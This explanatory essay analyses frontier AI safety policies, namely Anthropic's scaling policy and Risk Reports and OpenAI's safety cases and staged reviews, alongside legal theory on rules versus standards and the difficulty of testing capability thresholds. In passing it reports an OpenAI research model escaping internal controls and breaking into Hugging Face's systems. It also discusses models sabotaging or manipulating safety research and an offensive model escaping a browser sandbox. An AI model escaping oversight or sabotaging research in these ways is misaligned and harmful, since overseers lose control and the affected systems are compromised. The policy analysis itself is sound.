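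Anthropic has stated no penalty for failing to meet even its minimum commitments, the ones it made regardless of what competitors do. GovAI pointed out in March that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it fell short of them. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, but this did not oblige it to do so.

### What counts as a strong argument

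Anthropic doesn't define "strong", but it describes what the arguments will probably have to cover and expects more evidence as models improve. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer might rely mainly on evidence that its models aren't capable enough to carry it out. Once that becomes hard to show, the developer will probably need several kinds of evidence. It might restrict the models' access, review their code, monitor what they do, test whether they could sabotage work undetected, and look for signs that they tend to deceive people.

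At the automated-research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety argument, so Anthropic recommends a careful analysis of whether they have manipulated that research. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

The security recommendations show why someone might prefer an aim to a fixed list. Anthropic thinks something like RAND's level 4 would probably be enough at the two higher thresholds, but it ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. If two countries joined such a regime, their developers would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If a criminal group acquired tools that only governments had before, developers would need stronger security, and nobody would have to amend the policy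 first.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that two developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough. Karnofsky compares the arrangement he wants to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. Developers could make their own case that risk was low, as long as they addressed certain topics. But a drug company can't approve its own application, whereas for now Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on Anthropic's arguments.

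### Risk Reports, outside review and the Roadmap

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. The internal models covered must include at least any that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

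Anthropic must do more than list test results. For each danger, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry, and say why the benefits justify any risk it has found. It must also discuss whether decisions made since the last report still look reasonable.

Karnofsky believes that this kind of publication restrains a company even without forbidding anything. He worked on Anthropic's report on how it met the ASL-3 standard, and noticed that when someone later proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

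Version 3.4 makes use of this effect. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it has to keep its future practice in line with the description or report any noteworthy departure. Anthropic makes this mild commitment after building the safeguard, so it doesn't have to guess years in advance what will work. It can still abandon the safeguard later, but it has to report that it did.

The rules become stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and uses this argument to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.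 If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must both explicitly approve the report in addition to the two executives.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. The executives, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are significant enough to meet the second condition. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic shares a nearly complete report with them and asks for public comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company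 freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for requiring review so late: a reviewer who made unreasonable criticisms based on secret evidence would be hard to answer in public, and almost nobody had experience of such reviews. Independence is also hard to arrange, since Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the work. He hoped that a firm future requirement would make Anthropic practise and encourage reviewers to prepare. He and METR once gave the same reason for capability thresholds. He also conceded that the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier.

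The Roadmap lists Anthropic's ambitious but achievable goals. When drafting it, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved in each goal, whether those people thought it was possible, and what might make the company regret the promise. Anthropic can revise the goals but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it has failed to reach them.

Some of the first goals were easy to verify, but meeting them didn't show outsiders whether the models had become safer. In April, for example, Anthropic announced that it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. The red-teaming goal was more informative because it compared Anthropic's results with those of outside jailbreakers. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more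 detailed goals, so the Roadmap may become more demanding over time.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has moved towards standing duties without giving up its thresholds. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI's duties depend on whether a model has reached a High or Critical threshold. In July 2026 one of its research models escaped the company's internal controls and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has since described safety reviews that depend on both what a model can do and what the company is about to do with it.

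The first description came on 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that it should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns by trial and error. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI wants such an argument earlier, while a model is still in training. It calls the idea "an aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complicated behaviour at each level of capability.

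The guidelines give more detail on how people should challenge the argument than on what would make it good enough. According to 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from a different team writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The team running the training has to reply. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any of whom can veto the run.

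As 卜 also describes, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to verify the safety case. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. The safety case is therefore supposed to remain true throughout training, which makes the duty a standing one.

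Under OpenAI's guidelines, one unconvinced leader can stop a training run, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive internal objections but can proceed despite them. A company can therefore attach a strong consequence to a loosely worded duty. But everyone with this veto works for OpenAI. The company was also still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them within weeks.

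The process also depends on employees being willing to object. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. The three responded with an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the fear, OpenAI could still produce a dissenting report for every training run, but the reports would be much less useful.

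On 18 November, OpenAI described its reviews more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may also examine these decisions, and the same board committee oversees them. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can halt training or withhold the release.

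The most important evidence changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet trust training alone to make models behave safely. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Containment is no longer enough to show that the model is safe, so before that happens OpenAI must test whether the model behaves as intended and how easily the company can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI must also account for people who will deliberately misuse the model, so it runs more tests, publishes the results and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

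This kind of trigger avoids one weakness of capability thresholds. A company always knows when it is about to give a model to its staff or the public, so the review can begin without anyone having to decide whether the model has reached some level of ability. OpenAI still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a company under pressure could approve a weak case at every stage.

### Freedom to do nothing

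Karnofsky states the main objection to Anthropic's design himself: "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing." Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap, but its policy doesn't force it to make them good. Another company could adopt the same wording, set goals it was certain to meet, and publish a few uninformative pages every six months.

Karnofsky replies that outsiders can compare the reports and roadmaps instead of the policies that require them. If Anthropic's are good, he expects other companies to feel pressure to match them. He used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and that good wording would produce good behaviour. Now he expects committed employees at some companies to do good work under loosely worded policies, and competitors to then imitate the parts the public can see.

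He also thinks stricter wording wouldn't help much with a company that didn't care. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly by itself because of a voluntary policy. A company that had adopted strict thresholds to look responsible would drop them when they became expensive. This is a fair point against capability thresholds, since companies write and amend those themselves too.

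The comparison Karnofsky proposes requires several reports, but in March GovAI observed that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Readers also need enough information to tell a good argument from a confident one, and companies decide what to redact. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold shows that expert readers can find substantial points to dispute. But Karnofsky acknowledges that the pressure on companies will depend on how worried people are about AI, so it will be weakest when the public is complacent.

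GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could formally keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third. They also valued the Roadmap, because the old policy had referred to ASL-4 standards without properly defining them.

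They nevertheless described a significant loss. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of future protection and could lower it if competitors didn't do the same. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic no longer has to make the argument about misalignment that version 2.2 required once a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, although a Risk Report may include some of the same material. It still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress, which GovAI compared to "grading its own homework".

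GovAI suggested several duties that Anthropic could accept whatever its competitors did. Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment to the goals in its Roadmap, or require the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. It could also promise to work with new reviewing organisations, which would give people a reason to set them up.

These proposals largely avoid Karnofsky's worry about binding promises, because they don't require anyone to predict which safeguards a future model will need. A company can promise a number of staff today and decide later what they should work on. The weakness is that money, staff and signatures are inputs, and a well-staffed team may still fail. Requiring board approval would also bring back a capability threshold, but crossing it would trigger a board meeting rather than halt development, so the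 company would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed it.

By July, Anthropic had moved partway towards the proposals on oversight by giving the trust its powers over outside review. But version 3.4 contains neither a staffing minimum nor a general rule that the board must approve models above a certain capability. GovAI also recommended that Anthropic push harder for laws that bind all AI companies. This followed from Anthropic's own reasoning that one careful company can't make the industry safe by holding back alone.

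## What legal theory says about rules and standards

When Anthropic rewrote its own policy, it had to decide how much to settle in advance. The drafters of a law binding every AI company, which GovAI wanted Anthropic to push for, would face the same question. Legal scholars have debated it for decades. A rule specifies in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves part of that for someone to judge case by case. "Drive no faster than 60" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Some scholars call standards "principles".

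An if-then commitment with named safeguards is close to a pure rule, and a standing principle is a standard. Most of the legal arguments therefore apply to safety frameworks. The large exception is legal scholars' usual assumption that the person who judges compliance is not the person who has to comply.

### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice partly in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers have to work out in advance what the law should require. With a standard, much of that work falls later on the people who have to decide how to act and on whoever judges what they did. A rule is therefore a better investment the more often people use it.

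Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per use. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 10n. They break even at 10 uses, when each has cost 110. After 100 uses, the rule has cost 200 and the standard 1,010.

But this assumes that the rule stays correct. If it needs rewriting every k uses, its long-run cost per use is 100/k + 1. The standard's cost per use approaches 10, because it is written only once. The rule is then cheaper only if k exceeds 100/9, or about 11. A rule that lasts for 50 uses costs 3 per use, and one that lasts for 5 costs 21.

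For a capability threshold, a use is a decision about whether a particular model has crossed it. If a company makes four such decisions a year, the threshold has to last almost three years to be worth writing. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026 alone. (Rewording a threshold costs much less than starting again, so the example exaggerates the problem somewhat. But a company may also have to replace the tests, which stop being informative as models improve.)

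The result changes if companies share a threshold. Twelve companies that each make four decisions a year would use it 48 times a year, so it would save more effort than it took to write, even if somebody had to rewrite it every three months. If effort is the only consideration, the case for thresholds is stronger when a regulator or an industry body writes them for everyone than when each company writes its own.

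The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on the danger. Anthropic's threshold for basic weapons help has changed little since 2025, whereas the one for automated research keeps changing. The cost argument therefore favours a rule for the first and a standard for the second. Version 3.4 roughly follows this pattern, with a binding minimum level of protection for weapons and a looser programme of work for automated research. Anthropic gave other reasons for this arrangement, and lower cost would be a poor reason to have the loosest duties where the danger is greatest.

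Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act, but a standard's requirements may be settled only afterwards. Anthropic's engineers could start work on ASL-3 before they had a model that needed it because they knew roughly what the company would have to provide. Even then, staff disagreed about which insiders the security standard covered, so writing a requirement in advance doesn't guarantee that everybody will read it the same way.

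### Laws that cover too much or too little

A rule is over-inclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it permits harmful conduct. A speed limit of 60 is both, since it forbids driving at 65 on an empty motorway and permits driving at 60 in thick fog. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would have both faults, because some large models are harmless and some small, efficient ones may be harmful. Capability thresholds match the danger more closely, but OpenAI's are under-inclusive by design, because the company sets them only for harms it can measure.

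Kaplow argued that a law's level of detail is separate from whether it gets its content before or after people act. In his view, people who treat this poor fit as a reason to prefer standards, as many do, confuse the two. A speed limit with lower limits for fog, darkness and roads near schools would still be a rule, and a court could ignore those conditions when applying a "reasonable speed" standard. A rule that fits badly may only need more detail, which takes more work to write. This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for driving, because drafters know about fog but can't write an exception for a situation that hasn't occurred to them.

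Mistakes also affect the comparison. Suppose an ageing threshold leads to one more wrong decision in every ten than a standard would, and each wrong decision costs 200. That adds an average of 20 to each use of the rule, bringing its cost to at least 21 per use, compared with 10 for the standard, however long the rule lasts. Since a wrong decision about a dangerous model could do harm that far outweighs any drafting costs, the comparison for frontier AI depends mainly on which design leads to fewer serious mistakes.

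### Thirty-one standards against a thousand regulations

John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation at the Australian National University, thinks a few broad standards can give more certainty than many rules in complex, changing fields. He thinks two inspectors in those fields will often agree no more often about a precise rule than about a vague standard. The evidence comes from *The Politics of Legalism*, in which Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States, using reliability studies from both countries and their own observation of 103 inspections.

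After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 very broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another concerned a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements", and the two researchers at first agreed. American officials had instead divided requirements into narrower ones whenever industry, consumer groups or lawyers complained that they were vague. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements, and most American inspectors were checking over a thousand once state rules were included.

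To measure reliability in Australia, the researchers sent an experienced nurse to each home at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. They used a quota sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, one of which refused to take part. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", without seeing the other's ratings. On the standard for a homelike environment, their ratings matched in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes.

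The table sets the overall Australian result beside the American studies that Braithwaite and Braithwaite reviewed.

| Place | What inspectors assessed | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | 31 broad standards | One nurse alongside the official team; sample of 50 homes | Reliability of total scores 0.93, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | Official regulations | Federal team about a month after the state team; 20 homes | Both teams cited 8% of 437 deficiencies |
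| Tennessee | Official regulations | Second state team a day after the first; 21 homes | Second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts | Official regulations | Two teams at the same time; 13 homes | Both teams cited 58% of deficiencies |
| Wisconsin | 11 experimental criteria | Five two-person teams; nine homes | Average reliability 0.78 |

These results aren't all on the same scale, because the American percentages leave out every requirement that both teams thought the home had met. If two inspectors check the same 1,000 requirements and each cites 20 violations, five of them in common, they agree on 970 requirements, or 97%, but only five of the 35 violations, or 14%, appear on both lists. The time between visits also matters, although homes usually fix problems after an inspection, and in both Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems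 than the first. When two American teams visited at the same time, they agreed much more.

The researchers considered whether the Australian agreement merely reflected high pass rates. If two inspectors each rate 90% of homes as meeting a standard, they will both say "met" 81% of the time by chance. But for 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes received a "met" rating, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about successes.

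The last row of the table may be the best evidence, because it keeps the country the same. American professionals agreed fairly well about quality when they had only 11 criteria to consider. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on that simple measure correlated at only 0.12 with the number of violations government inspectors cited.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute the American results partly to overload. Nobody can check a thousand requirements in one visit, so inspectors forgot some and cited a familiar few repeatedly. They typically formed an impression of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite, sometimes finding several and sometimes stretching one to fit. The team leader then marked everything else as met without discussing or even reading it. Officials had written so many requirements to reduce inspectors' discretion, but having so many to choose from gave inspectors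 more discretion.

An over-inclusive rule could make this worse. In Chicago, the researchers watched an inspector find a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which was against the regulations. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting. The inspector sensibly ignored the violation but warned the managers that a colleague might not.

An Australian inspection team could keep all 31 standards in mind. Its members listed the evidence for and against each one, collected more if they didn't have enough, and explained their ratings to the home's managers. If a home appealed against enforcement, the team had to show its worksheets to a review panel. The standards were vague, but the inspectors knew that the residents' opinion counted, so they asked whether the residents liked the food rather than whether it was good in general.

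Detailed procedures also let managers target whatever inspectors measured. An American inspector who had to count the residents at each activity might find that staff had raised the number by wheeling in people who were asleep.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had flaws. The Australian figures measure agreement only within a state, and the researchers' own observations suggested serious disagreement between states. Inspectors can also agree and be wrong. American inspectors watched staff giving out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems because they didn't look. Similarly, two reviewers might both accept an AI company's safety argument because neither had examined the evidence behind it.

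The Australian standards were also both vaguer and far fewer than the rules they were compared with, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Anthropic has only four capability thresholds, so assessors are unlikely to forget one. The study is therefore weak evidence against thresholds, but it is a good warning about what might happen if regulators tried to improve them by adding hundreds of detailed tests and controls.

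Kalderimis, Nixon and Smith make a more cautious version of Braithwaite's claim in *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*. They treat certainty as a goal and discretion as one of the tools for reaching it. Giving officials discretion sometimes makes their decisions less predictable and sometimes more so. It is often unclear in advance which will happen, because the effect depends on how people respond to the law in practice.

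### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, most of whom worked at GovAI, applied this literature to the question of how specific a government should be when it regulates frontier AI developers. A law could require frontier systems to be "safe and secure", or it could require developers to test them with a particular protocol. Many options lie in between, and one law can be specific about some things and general about others. For each of nine safety practices, including capability testing, protection of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities, they asked how specific the requirement could be and who should specify it.

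They propose that policymakers begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, with rules for the few things that are ready for them. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor developers' compliance, while governments urgently build up regulators' skills and resources. The requirements should probably become more specific as everyone learns what works.

Kaplow's analysis suggests that a practice is ready for a rule once people face the same decision often and the right answer has stopped changing. Anthropic's requirement that two people authorise access to model weights might already qualify, because the decision comes up repeatedly and the reason for the control doesn't depend on what the latest model can do. Arguments about whether a model might sabotage research are much further from being ready for a rule.

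A law can also combine detailed rules with a general principle. Tax systems do this with anti-abuse provisions, which let the authorities challenge arrangements that satisfy the rules but defeat their purpose. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes these provisions as notoriously hard to apply, especially in countries with long and detailed tax codes, but arguably essential to public trust in the tax system. An AI regulator could similarly set thresholds while keeping a general duty to manage catastrophic risk.

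Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions and say that more rules might be better if some of them are wrong. Three are that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. A detailed rule written under these conditions would soon be out of date. A fourth is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which is why the proposal needs close oversight. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department but less so for a small one.

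The other two assumptions are that the regulator has limited expertise and access to information, and that it is better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The proposal depends heavily on the second assumption, because ignorance makes both jobs harder. An agency that doesn't understand sabotage tests can't write a good rule about them, and it may also miss a bad safety argument.

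Assessment may be easier, because the company does the initial work and a reviewer can concentrate on the weakest steps. METR identified a specific disagreement with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold without designing a whole safety policy. But METR specialises in testing AI models. A new agency would need people with similar skills, and access to the evidence that a company leaves out of its public report. If the agency had neither, a simple rule might protect the public better, because officials could at least check whether the company had followed it.

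When METR proposed capability thresholds in 2023, it similarly wanted developers to move from broad principles to specific commitments. Anthropic has largely gone in the opposite direction. By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, that could be a sensible correction if Anthropic wrote its rules too early. But they recommended combining principles with close outside oversight, and Anthropic adopted looser duties without giving anyone outside the company the power to reject its arguments.

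### When the company is also the judge

Normally, a legislature writes the law, a company follows it, and a court or regulator decides whether the company has complied. Under a voluntary safety framework, the company does all three. It can misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold, just as it can overrate its own safety argument. But bias is a bigger problem for standards than for rules, because standards usually leave more for the company to decide.

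In the earlier example, suppose that a company judging its own standard makes one more wrong decision in every ten than it would under a rule, and that each wrong decision again costs 200. The standard then costs 30 per use. A rule is cheaper if 100/k + 1 is less than 30, so it has to last for only about four uses instead of 12. A threshold that needs rewriting every few model generations may therefore be worth having when there is no independent judge, even if it may be a waste of effort when there is one.

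The costs also fall on different people. Kaplow was asking how lawmakers should choose, and lawmakers can count everyone's costs. A company pays to write and apply its framework, but if a model caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people. The design that is cheapest for the company may therefore be the wrong one for the public. Executives who judge their own compliance can also predict fairly well what they will accept, while everyone else has to wait to find out.

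The nursing-home research contains some encouraging evidence about self-assessment. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes against the 31 standards. The directors gave higher marks than the inspectors had, but agreed with them 92% of the time on average, and the two sets of total scores had a correlation of 0.88. People can apparently judge themselves quite accurately even against vague standards. But these directors rated their homes soon after an official inspection, and 93% of directors in Australia had taken a course on what the standards meant. We can infer little from their accuracy about how they would have rated themselves if no inspector had ever visited.

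Inspectors could also check a director's claim that residents liked the food by asking the residents that same day. Nobody can check so directly a claim that catastrophe is unlikely, and years without a disaster might reflect good safeguards or good luck. Inspectors of frontier AI would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as test results and near misses, and the company produces most of it.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought that standards work only where the people concerned form something like a community and argue about what the standards mean. Otherwise, they warned, standards would lead to "unchecked domination". In Australia that community included government, industry, unions and consumer groups, and the Braithwaites thought it had worked only very briefly. The outside reviewers, researchers and journalists who read AI companies' safety reports could become such a community,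 but they can't make a company answer them.

Courts make standards more predictable over time by publishing their reasons and following earlier decisions. Anthropic's Risk Reports could partly do the same for its standards, since the company has to explain its reasoning and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. But courts are independent of the parties, and a losing party can often appeal. To play a court's role for frontier AI, a reviewer would need to see the full evidence and be able to reject the company's argument. Anthropic's outside reviewers see nearly all of its report but can't stop the company from going ahead.

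## Whether anyone can tell that a threshold has been crossed

Even a reviewer with a court's powers would need a way to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By late 2026 companies had tried to determine this for three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI settled the cyber question in under four weeks, while Anthropic spent much longer on the other two and got less clear answers.

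### Biology: when every model passes

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. Nine months and several models later, it still had no definite answer. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough for a strong argument that it was high.

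Easy tests become less informative as models improve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could coach a novice through making a weapon, and that any model able to do so would pass the tests. A pass raises that chance to about 71% if only 10% of harmless models also pass, but to only about 24% if 80% of them do. A failure would still clear the model in either case, but Anthropic's models had mostly stopped failing.

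Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions. The results were also ambiguous. Anthropic says one reason is that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A trial of this kind is hard to do quickly because it needs so many participants. For example, 5% of novices might be able to complete a set of laboratory tasks using only a search engine, and 10% with a model's help. Researchers would then need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 in each, they would expect two or three successes without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The organisers have to recruit all these people, give them laboratory space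 and supervise them for as long as the work takes.

A late result is also more useful for confirming danger than for ruling it out. If people did much better with last year's model, this year's model very probably helps at least as much, but if they did no better, this year's model might still help. So a company can clear a model if it fails an easy test, or show that it is dangerous if it clearly helps people in a trial. If the model passes the test and no trial has shown that it helps, the company has not established whether it is dangerous.

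Anthropic handled this uncertainty fairly well internally by treating a model that might have crossed the threshold as though it had. The uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would let it show governments and competitors convincing evidence of danger and persuade them to act. It now says that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can choose to spend its own money guarding against a possible danger, but it will find it harder to persuade competitors to do the same.

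The higher biology threshold in version 3.4 would be even harder to test. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could develop and release a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19, using a model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic revised this wording in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. But a literal test would require one team to develop such a weapon and a control group to try with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, so Anthropic will always have to judge this threshold from indirect evidence.

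### Cyber: evidence that a program can check

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or mount new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that the company could not rule out this level of ability in its forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had reached that view after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It slowed parts of Astra's development while it investigated, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

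The investigation began with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen answers during training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing far less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

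Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web file, Astra's code escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain it, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

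Security researchers outside OpenAI also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of attack tasks, including FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
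| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, whole attacks from planning to execution | 27% | 59% |

The difficulty labels are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones. The Elite row is more important, because Astra would have fallen short if OpenAI had defined Critical as the ability to solve tasks like those. The tests measured how much the model could do, but OpenAI still had to decide how much capability counted as Critical.

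The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already obtained similarly clear results from earlier models by testing whether they could break into simulated company networks from start to finish. In one network, called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete them all, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI warns that its simulated networks lack features of well-defended real ones, such as people trying to stop the attacker and penalties for setting off alarms.

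The evidence about Astra may not fit OpenAI's definition exactly. The definition requires exploits in "many" systems, but OpenAI's published examples come from one browser, one operating system and V8. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI concluded that Astra could work without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. A person who chose the target and set up the tools would arguably be intervening without guiding each step. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, so these gaps matter less than they would if a company used the same words to argue that a model had not crossed the threshold.

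### Automated research: a threshold that kept changing

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. One part covered AI that could replace an entry-level researcher, and the other covered AI that could produce two years of progress in one year. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, kept both parts. Version 3.0 removed the fixed safety levels that these thresholds had triggered. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic revised how it would apply the research threshold, and it did so again in version 3.4, in July 2026.

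A company can now meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion a year would qualify. This is much more demanding than replacing an entry-level researcher.

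The other way to cross the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The accelerated rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to produce still faster acceleration if it continues.

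Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. At twice the rate of progress, the company would make two normal years' progress in one. The gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because each year's improvement multiplies the last. Version 2.2 worked the same way, but with an estimated baseline of 35-fold a year.

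Anthropic warns that this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and the example shows how large the difference can be. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, the remaining 27-fold gain has to come from better algorithms, which means three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to include the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In her simple model, computing power and labour matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the amount of labour. Tripling the pace would therefore take nine times as much labour, and doubling productivity would raise the pace by only about 41%. In Anthropic's example, that doubling would increase the yearly gain from 9-fold to about 14-fold, making overall progress about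 21% faster, which is far short of the threshold.

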